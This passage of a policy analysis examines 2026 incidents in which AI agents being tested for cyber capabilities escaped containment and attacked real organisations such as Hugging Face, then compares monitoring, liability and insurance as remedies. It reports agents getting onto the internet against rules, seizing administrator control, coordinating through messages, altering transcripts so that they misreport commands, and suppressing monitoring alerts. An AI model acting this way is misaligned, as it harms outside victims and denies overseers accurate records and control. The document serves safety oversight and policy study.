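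OpenAI's staff also had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on the shared service and getting onto the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and testing resumed on July 7, but the agents got back onto the internet the next day.

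Each of these was a near miss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them. The June 27 alert shows that monitoring can work and still not help. The tool noticed the activity and staff identified its source, but no rule obliged them to stop the test. OpenAI also admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

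Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to Dubach's summary of its findings. On July 16 it announced the attack and said it had informed law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

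On July 19, OpenAI traced an alert to its own agents. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They told Hugging Face on July 20, but it had already replaced two of those logins. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore better at detecting a threat to OpenAI than harm to an outsider. OpenAI may have placed its sensors that way by chance, but one would also expect this pattern when a company does not bear the whole loss.

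### Who ran the Anthropic tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. The case falls between an in-house test and a contractor's test because Anthropic and Irregular shared the work, though press coverage often groups it with the tests that Irregular ran. Irregular built the test environments and, according to ComplexDiscovery, also operated them. Anthropic supplied the prompt and had the transcripts, and in a later assessment it described the tests as ones it regularly runs before a release.

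Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic did not know that the environment it was using had internet access, and Irregular was also unaware of the error in the prompt.

The harm varied. One model got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

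Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It found suspicious transcripts that day, stopped all its cyber tests, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it told Irregular and notified the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

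Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. The company found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had left out, while gathering material for an outside review by METR that had not yet started. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, before the summer, the company had watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find such rare failures. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. At the 20 per cent rate used for rechecks in Gujarat, the chance would have been 74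 per cent. An automatic check for any outside connection would have been more useful, since a closed environment should have none.

### Meta and Google

During a test, Meta's Muse Spark model got onto the internet and exploited a security flaw at another company. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access, according to a CNN report that Willison quotes on his blog. Fortune (2026) says the news site The Information broke the story in early August. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told the BBC the cause was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

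Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May during another Irregular test. It guessed a password at one and used login details it found online at the other two. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had until then been one of the few developers without such a disclosure.

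Google said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself each time. But Gemini had already entered three companies' systems by then. Stopping may have limited the damage, but it is not evidence that anyone was supervising the test. Google made sure the three companies knew, according to a statement in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. A spokesperson also told reporters that Google had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

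Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's disclosure, and told Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a break-in during one of its tests, and it informed the other developers at around the same time. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's search seems to have revealed a fault that had affected at least three other clients. When several developers share a contractor, an inspection by one benefits them all, so each has a reason to leave the inspecting to the others.

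### Irregular's account and its clients' accounts

Irregular responded in August with *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which describes a single underlying issue that arose from one test scenario and affected fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The firm blames "human oversight" for giving the fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of thousands of simulations. It also points out that logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, so ordinary security tools flag permitted attacks along with forbidden ones.

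The failure rate is consistent with Anthropic's figures. The single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the matching name explains only one of those incidents. An open internet connection could explain all three, but the fault would then lie in how Irregular set up its environments, not in one unlucky choice of name.

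The clients also disagree about who was responsible. Meta blamed Irregular for the error. Anthropic wrote that both sides could have checked the connection and read the logs more thoroughly, and that it was fixing the problems as if it alone were responsible. CTech noted that OpenAI did not blame Irregular. Irregular's promise to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers best fits Anthropic's account, because it implies that the two sides had not agreed on what the set-up was.

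In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists criticised Irregular's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it gave no dates, did not say who was responsible for each correction and offered no way to check that the corrections had worked. Justin Elze, of the security firm TrustedSec, thought that Irregular should have solved how to read its logs before it sold testing services. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment in public, but Google's case was still not public. A contractor that protects its clients' confidences may be unable to give outsiders a full count of its own failures.

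### How long the failures went unnoticed

The table covers the cases with known dates. These include a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that also led models from OpenAI and Anthropic to act outside the permitted range.

| Case | Who ran the test | Failure began | Tester or developer noticed | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
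| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | April | July 23–24 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | January | August | About 7 months |
| Google | Irregular | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | July 25 or later | July 28 | 3 days at most |

OpenAI noticed its in-house failure, the attack on Hugging Face, much sooner than anyone noticed the failures in Irregular's environments. But the attack was also much easier to notice. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and earlier agents had crashed a service that OpenAI used every day. The failures in Irregular's environments involved a handful of runs, some of them against sites with weak security. OpenAI had its first warning in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Its monitoring gave it more information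 about its own systems than it had about Irregular's, but it still did not stop the test in time.

AISI, also an outside organisation, was the quickest to respond. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so it had an obvious reason to watch the traffic. Anthropic had less reason to do so because it believed its models had no connection.

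The hypothesis from reinsurance assumes that a principal finds it expensive to monitor an outsider. Anthropic's case doesn't fit this assumption well, because the company already had the transcripts, could have checked them in April, and needed only two days to find three incidents in them. The network settings were probably harder to see. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and complained that its first reply had not addressed the question. OpenAI and Google may have seen even less of their tests, since Irregular had to tell them what had happened.

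These cases cannot show whether employees or contractors run safer tests. Only one of the incidents happened in an in-house test. The cases involving Irregular had the same contractor and, by Irregular's account, the same fault, so they are closer to one observation than to several. Nobody has published a count of the in-house and contracted tests that went well. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to disclose, so the companies with the most incidents on record may be those that searched most thoroughly.

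The companies involved wrote most of the accounts, and they later revised some of their first conclusions. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now thinks the models played down evidence that the targets were real and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task.

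### Who paid, and what changed

The organisations that the models attacked had to close the security gaps and replace stolen logins. The developers and Irregular did not mention compensation in their disclosures. According to The Record, it was still unclear in August whether any victims of the Irregular tests were considering legal action. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure and stopped all work with the research model that had led the attack. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models.

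Irregular paused the affected tests and received a lot of bad publicity, but OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were still working with it, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Clients cannot easily threaten to leave because they have so few alternatives. Irregular could probably afford a financial penalty, since investors reportedly valued it at $450 million in 2025, but none of its clients has announced one.

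The developers responded to both kinds of failure mainly with more monitoring. OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning to every task in which a model can use tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On-call staff would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that assessment already knowing what the system had to find.

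Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which it says it also follows. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, tell the model which systems it may attack, and watch each run so it can stop any that goes out of bounds. Anthropic did not say what would happen to a partner that broke these commitments. OpenAI promised a similar review of its outside testing, including when a test must stop and how quickly a tester must report an incident. Irregular is expanding its manual review and setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment.

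Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old incidents. The system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the case of the booby-trapped package because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A record of network traffic would not have depended on that claim.

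## Making losses count: fees, liability and insurance for AI safety work

A developer could write a charge for errors into its next testing contract with a firm like Irregular. A legislature could make the developer pay for harm or buy insurance, either of which would give it a stronger reason to supervise its testers.

### Six ways to make someone pay

| Instrument | Who pays after a failure | What triggers payment | How soon and how often |
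|---|---|---|---|
| Fee holdback | The testing firm | Someone finds a danger that the firm missed | Within a year, if anyone else is looking |
| Later penalty | The testing firm | A regulator or court finds that the work was careless | Rarely, and often years later |
| Indemnity | The party that promised to cover the other's losses | An outsider makes a claim | Rarely, and after a legal dispute |
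| Professional liability cover | The testing firm up to its deductible, then its insurer | A client or victim makes a successful claim | Claims are rare, but the premium can change every year |
| Mandatory developer insurance | The developer up to its deductible, then its insurer up to a limit | The developer's models harm other people | Fairly often for small harms, perhaps never for the largest |
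| Index-based payout | Investors | Incidents across the industry pass a set number | Depends on the number |

A holdback is the simplest of these to write, but an ordinary one may be too small. In the earlier invented example, careful testing cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance of a near miss from 40 to 20 per cent, so a risk-neutral contractor needed to have at least $500,000 at risk to justify the testing. If the developer holds back a fifth of the fee, the fee must be at least $2.5 million. With a fee of $400,000, the contractor has only $80,000 at risk, and careful testing saves it $16,000 on average.

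A year is probably long enough for failures like those of 2026, since no dated incident went unnoticed for more than about seven months. A missed capability could take longer to discover, because people might not try to use it until the model has been on sale for some time. The contract should also let an outsider decide whether the firm has forfeited the money, because the developer saves money by finding the firm at fault.

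Penalties that arrive years later have a poor record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top marks to bad loans because a stricter agency would have lost its clients at once. According to Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

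A regulator can also withdraw a careless auditor's licence, which deters even a firm with few assets because the firm would lose its future income. But the threat is weaker when there are few firms to license. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain, and the AI testing market is even smaller.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and either the developer or the testing firm can give one. A testing firm that indemnifies the developer has more reason to be careful. If the developer indemnifies the testing firm instead, a small organisation can accept dangerous work without risking bankruptcy, but it has less reason to be careful. Many service contracts also cap what the supplier can owe. A cap equal to the $400,000 fee would prevent the developer from collecting the full $500,000 near-miss penalty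 in the example.

These terms bind only the parties that sign them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) favours letting developers, users and intermediaries divide liability broadly as they choose by contract, except for harm to third parties. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract in which it could have negotiated over the risk of OpenAI's tests.

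Professional liability cover gives victims and clients more money to claim from, but the contractor can then lose only the deductible. If a $100,000 deductible replaced the $500,000 penalty, careful testing would save the contractor $20,000 a year, a fifth of what the testing costs. The insurer would have to provide the rest of the incentive.

An index-based payout has a different weakness, which is that advanced AI has so few developers that one of them can move the index by itself. When thousands of companies contribute to an index, a careless one gains nothing, because its own failures hardly change the total. But suppose four AI developers average five incidents a year each, and investors pay out once the total reaches 25. One developer can trigger the payment alone by having ten incidents instead of five. The total also depends on what companies admit, and Google confirmed its break-ins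 only after a newspaper reported them.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* instead proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds and pay investors a base rate of interest plus a surcharge, adjusted according to an independent rating of their safety practices. The surcharge could change before a disaster happened, but it would depend on monitoring, so it would be only as accurate as the assessors' ratings.

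### What a testing organisation could afford

METR announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator. It raised the money for research, risk assessments and incident investigations, not as a reserve against claims. Even so, the $500,000 near-miss penalty is less than 1 per cent of that sum, and the $10 million penalty for a severe incident is about 14 per cent.

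Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States to suggest what an AI catastrophe might cost. That is about 225,000 times METR's commitments. Every evaluator and developer is judgment-proof for harm of this size.

METR therefore has enough money for a moderate penalty to matter, but little reason to accept one. Even a careful team would want at least $100,000 a year to accept the penalty in the example, and METR does its assessments unpaid. A penalty without a fee would move donors' money to the developer, or whoever received the fine, and would probably lead METR to do fewer assessments.

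### The argument for insurers as referees

Gabriel Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished his July 2026 essay in August. In it, he argues against one of the most popular proposals for regulating AI. Under that proposal, the government would set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify that developers meet them. Developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO.

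Weil expects IVOs to become lenient for the same reason the rating agencies did, because a developer can look for the one that grades most gently. He objects to the usual answer, that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that passes everyone. The government would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVO's technical judgments, and if it had that expertise, it would have had less reason to hand the work to IVOs.

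Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. People trust its tests even though manufacturers now pay for them. But when the laboratory began in 1894, its backers were fire insurers, who lost money if it approved wiring that burned a building down. Weil argues that manufacturer-paid testing works today because the people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might injure, so they want a strict test. A company that buys access to an AI model may care much less about a cyberattack on somebody else.

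He would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the verification to the insurer. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. It may have to pay claims for as long as the policy runs, so it also has reason to keep checking. It could hire METR or Irregular to run the tests, and they would then answer to a client that loses money if they miss something.

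The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, so some of the original conflict would remain. But if the insurer's leniency led to a loss, the insurer would have to pay for it, provided that the policy covered the loss and the insurer could afford it.

Insurers have influenced safety in this way before. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) cites car insurers that advise customers on driving and offer discounts to safe drivers. The Institute for Law & AI adds telematics, devices that record how a customer drives. These devices monitor drivers, as the on-board computers in lorries do, which suggests that loss-based contracts between companies often work by giving someone a reason to pay for monitoring.

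### Why a monitor needs its own stake

The theory behind this argument comes from reinsurance. Plantin (2005), in *Does Reinsurance Need Reinsurers?*, asked why specialist reinsurers exist when insurers could raise money from ordinary investors. He argued that a reinsurer can tell, at least in part, whether an insurer is handling its claims carefully, while ordinary investors cannot. The reinsurer's willingness to risk its own capital therefore reassures them.

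In Plantin's model, an insurer has a good year with probability p if it works carefully and p − Δp if it does not. Careless work gives it a private benefit B, such as the effort it saves. If R₁ is the insurer's share of the proceeds of a good year, it will be careful only if

p · R₁ ≥ (p − Δp) · R₁ + B, which simplifies to R₁ ≥ B/Δp.

An insurer with little capital may have to promise so much of the proceeds to investors that its own share falls below this level. A reinsurer can help by monitoring, which costs it c and lowers the benefit of carelessness from B to b. But outside investors cannot see whether the reinsurer monitors, so it has a moral hazard problem too. By the same calculation, its share R₂ must be at least c/Δp.

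The formula shows when an AI insurer gains from checking a developer. Suppose checking costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a large covered loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The insurer gains only if it would lose more than $200 million. If it has written a $500 million policy but passed 80 per cent of the risk to reinsurers, it stands to lose $100 million. Checking then saves it $1 million a year on average, so it will not check unless the reinsurers insist or pay part of the cost.

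Some companies that sell insurance have no such stake. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* describes a plan to insure AI products through a "managing general agent", a company that sells policies but finds a reinsurer to pay the claims. Under Plantin's reasoning, customers should be reassured by the agent's safety checks only if the agent shares in the losses or the reinsurer does its own checks.

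Insurers also need oversight, because they collect premiums years before they learn what the claims will cost. Plantin quotes a 2002 letter to shareholders in which the investor Warren Buffett said most managers in liability and accident insurance have a "natural tendency" to set aside too little for claims. An insurer covering AI could likewise report profits for several years on policies it had priced far too low. Weil accepts that insurers need adequate capital and that the insured company must bear part of each loss.

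Plantin's model complicates the hypothesis that monitoring suits affiliated parties and loss-based contracts suit unaffiliated ones. The model covers only reinsurance between separate companies, yet the reinsurer still monitors, and its monitoring is credible because it shares the losses. A developer that wants to rely on an outside firm's inspections might therefore do best to give that firm a moderate financial stake in their accuracy.

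Plantin offers a theoretical model but doesn't test it with data. Plantin also assumes that the monitor knows the business. Reinsurers understand claims files because they have handled thousands of them, but few insurers have staff who could judge whether a test environment will contain an AI agent.

### What insurers cannot see or pay for

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes this lack of information as the most basic obstacle. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them or whether the controls the customers describe exist. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, but an insurer would face the same questions about a developer.

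Insurers also have little loss history from which to calculate a price. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had been lost, and that nuclear insurers set prices for reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to take on the risk, and they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. That surcharge would give developers a reason to let assessors in. Insurers already sell some cover for AI, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

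Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* expects nervous insurers to push the industry towards clearer safety standards, and cites their early doubts about cyber risk. According to CSIS, however, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to charge for the risk but not how to reduce it. If AI insurance developed the same way, a careful developer might pay the same premium as a careless one that filled in the insurer's questionnaire well.

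Insurers can also refuse to provide cover. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that AIG and W.R. Berkley, two large insurers, are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies, and that specialised cover is still scarce. A law requiring developers to buy cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban until an insurer offered it. Weil thinks that a developer which cannot afford its premium should slow down or change course, but if every insurer refuses, the reason could be that they know too little about the risk rather than that the risk is large.

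As one remedy, Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory programme in which the government indemnifies developers and charges them according to their risk, so that it can influence them directly rather than through an insurer. He would also make developers strictly liable, so they would pay even if they had been careful, and exclusively liable, so nobody else would have to pay. A testing firm that missed a danger would then owe the victims nothing, and would share the loss only if its contract with the developer required it.

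Catastrophic harm is the hardest problem for any of these schemes. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of ordinary harm, and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average yearly harm is $5 million from ordinary failures and $100 million from catastrophe. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay $5 million a year for ordinary failures but only $1 million for catastrophe. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the discount on the premium would be tiny.

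Weil concedes that premiums will hardly reflect these extreme risks, but argues that the same precautions often reduce both smaller and extreme harms, since the weak containment behind the Hugging Face attack could also lead to something far worse. This is plausible for containment and security against theft, but less convincing for biological weapons, because a model could cause no insured losses for years and then contribute to an enormous one.

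For the extreme risks he suggests other tools, including one modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law under which the owners of every licensed reactor contribute after an accident at any of them. If AI developers shared losses this way, each would have a reason to care about the others' precautions and to look for faults that also affect its rivals, as Anthropic seems to have done when it searched its transcripts.

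He also suggests that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to cover the risk of the catastrophe that almost happened. If a careless practice has one chance in 10,000 a year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and one chance in 50 of causing a near miss that reaches a court, the right award is $5 billion. The award comes much sooner than a catastrophe would. But if the chance of catastrophe is really one in a million, the right award is $50 million, and a court would have no reliable way to choose between the two figures.

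### The case for licensed verifiers

A verifier can examine a risk that has not yet caused a loss or that no insurer will cover. A government could tell an IVO to check whether an AI system helps users with biological weapons, even if that risk has little effect on insurance premiums. This is probably the best reason to keep verifiers even where insurance is compulsory.

Supporters also think private bodies can keep up with the technology better than legislators can. The academic version of the idea comes from *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, proposes that government set the outcomes everyone must achieve, so that careful developers do not lose business to careless ones. It relies on liability law to give force to the oversight, so on this point it is closer to Weil than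 the dispute suggests.

Supporters disagree about what a developer should get in return for certification. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the policy writer Dean Ball would let developers opt in and protect those that do from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Weil objects that this protection replaces a general incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the certificate.

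Scholl thinks assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. The reform in Gujarat suggests a way to keep some competition. Auditors there could not compete for plants, but they competed for a bonus based on accuracy.

Compulsory verification has a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). In the same report, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted developers to let them back in.

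### Who chooses, who pays and who is liable under current law

Published accounts of SB 813, California's main law on IVOs, contradict each other. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed. According to the legislature's record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a committee held the bill in May 2025, but the Senate revived and passed it in January 2026. When Weil's essay appeared, the bill was waiting for a hearing in the Assembly. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026.

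The part that Weil most disliked was dropped. An early version of the bill required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

| Law or bill | Must developers hire a verifier? | Who chooses and pays | Effect on liability |
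|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House | Yes, the largest ones | Typically the developer | – |
| Connecticut's pilot, enacted in spring 2026 | – | Typically the developer | Certification helps in court but is not a complete shield |
| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | No | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

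The dash marks points that the published summaries leave out. Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs, so revoking one licence could remove a fifth of the market. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs report to federal overseers as well as to the developers that hire them. It has bipartisan support, but in September 2026 one supporter was still asking for a committee vote.

Laws in Illinois, New York and California also make developers publish a safety framework. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, argues that this leaves developers "grading their own homework". Publishing a framework does not settle who should check it or pay for the check.

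SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. An IVO must not agree to payment that depends on the results of its assessment. It is unclear whether this rules out a holdback, because an IVO that reports a danger is certain to receive its full fee, while one that reports none may lose the part held back. A bonus for matching a second team's measurements has the same problem in a milder form. If the agency wants to allow either, it should say so in the criteria.

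A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bars them from auditing a company if they have an interest in it that could reasonably impair their independence, and from negotiating for a job there during the audit. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor can therefore lose its business over a conflict of interest before anyone is harmed.

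Anthropic has proposed a federal rule that would require developers to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal at length. California's governor has asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for audits. Their report was due in November 2026.

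### California's suit against OpenAI

Existing law can also make a developer pay. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

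Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks financial penalties, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

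As an incentive, the suit has a clear advantage over waiting for a catastrophe because it targets events that happen more often. Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and his complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If courts treat such events as violations, a developer faces losses often enough to affect how it runs its tests.

The size of those losses is hard to predict. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT, is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 80 violations would cost $800,000, a trivial amount for a large developer. The total could be far larger if a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, and having to surrender profits might cost even more.

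OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, so it has no contractor to share the loss with. Its testers will not pay either, except through a fall in the value of any shares they hold. A judgment against the company would therefore affect its safety staff mainly through closer supervision, larger budgets or stricter rules on when to stop a test.

The complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that expects its reports to become evidence has a reason to publish less and perhaps to search less thoroughly for incidents, which would make near misses harder to count. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less carries a legal risk too. A court or legislature could give developers more reason to disclose by penalising an incident more heavily when the developer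 hid it or failed to look for it.

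## Matching the instrument to the team and the task

Whether a safety team is in-house or contracted matters less to the choice between monitoring and a loss-based contract than the reinsurance hypothesis implies. A contractor that hands over its logs can be easy to monitor, and a manager may know her own staff too well to penalise them. Five questions about the particular job are more useful.

### Five questions

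1. What does it cost to see the work? If it costs little, the developer should inspect. The cost includes reading what the developer collects. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access still left 9.2 million for its AI model Claude to review. The information must also depend on effort. A contractor's invoice for 500 hours is cheap to read and nearly uninformative.

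2. Do measurable failures come soon and often? If so, pay can depend on them. If not, the developer can look for an earlier fault that makes the harm possible. Break-ins were very rare in the tests that Anthropic searched, but the internet connection was open whether or not a model used it. A contract can penalise the open connection. A missed capability has no such early sign, so the developer has to plant weaknesses or repeat some of the tests.

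3. Can the team pay for its failures? A penalty larger than the team's means adds nothing to its incentive. If the largest sum it could pay is too small to make care worthwhile, the developer should spend its money on inspection.

4. Can the team hide its failures? If it can, someone else should keep the record. In August 2026 Irregular, the testing contractor, had declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those that three developers had announced, according to The Record. The tested model may also falsify the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face and found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The alterations were small, but they are a reason to keep logs where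 neither the team nor the model can change them.

5. Does the party that hires the team want to hear bad news? If it doesn't, better control over the team may make matters worse, and the team should answer to someone else.

If the work is easy to inspect and the client wants to know the truth, inspection should come first. A financial stake is worth adding when failures are frequent, the team can afford to pay for them, and someone outside the team counts them. If inspections are expensive, the client can pay for them only after a near miss or when a random draw selects the work. If none of these arrangements suits the work, it is best left to people on a fixed salary, with a second team repeating some of it.

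### Five tasks

The answers below are judgments about a typical case. Red-teaming means attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, and a red team paid "by the piece" earns a bounty for each attack that works.

| Task | Cheap to see? | Failures soon and often? | Can the team pay? | Can it hide them? | Does the client want bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | In-house, mostly; contracted, only with access to the firm's machines | No | Employees, no; some firms, yes | Yes, by stopping early | Less so near a launch |
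| Alignment assessment during training | In-house, yes; contracted, only on site | Flawed exercises, yes; dangerous behaviour, rarely | Seldom | Yes, by dismissing alerts | Less so if it means retraining |
| Hosting cyber tests | Yes, if the developer gets the network logs | Open connections, fairly; break-ins, rarely | Employees, no; larger firms, yes | Yes, unless someone else records the traffic | Usually |
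| Red-teaming by the piece | The attacks, yes; the effort, no | Successes are frequent | It has nothing to pay | It earns more by reporting | Usually, though each finding costs money |
| Incident investigation | In-house, yes; contracted, mostly | No | Seldom | Yes, by leaving things out | Often not |

These answers lead to the following recommendations.

| Task | Team | Recommended mix | Evidence |
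|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | In-house | Salary, planted weaknesses, and reviewers who do not know which answer the company wants | Laboratory studies of bias among internal auditors; the remedies rest on theory alone |
| | Contracted | Flat fee, repeat tests of a random sample, planted weaknesses | Gujarat experiment for the fee and repeat tests; planted weaknesses rest on theory alone |
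| Alignment assessment during training | In-house | Automatic monitoring, and a second reader for some dismissed alerts | Anthropic's account of alerts that reviewers wrongly dismissed |
| | Contracted | Work on site with training records, no pay linked to losses, and a public list of refused requests | Theory alone: the newest agreements have similar terms but no results yet |
| Hosting cyber tests | In-house | An alarm on every outside connection, and a restart only with approval from outside the test team | One case, the Hugging Face attack |
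| | Contracted | Inspection, repeat checks, a holdback and insurance | The 2026 incidents for inspection, Gujarat for repeat checks; the rest is theory alone |
| Red-teaming by the piece | In-house | Salary instead of bounties | Theory alone |
| | Contracted | A bounty for each attack that others can repeat, with an outside judge of duplicates | Theory alone |
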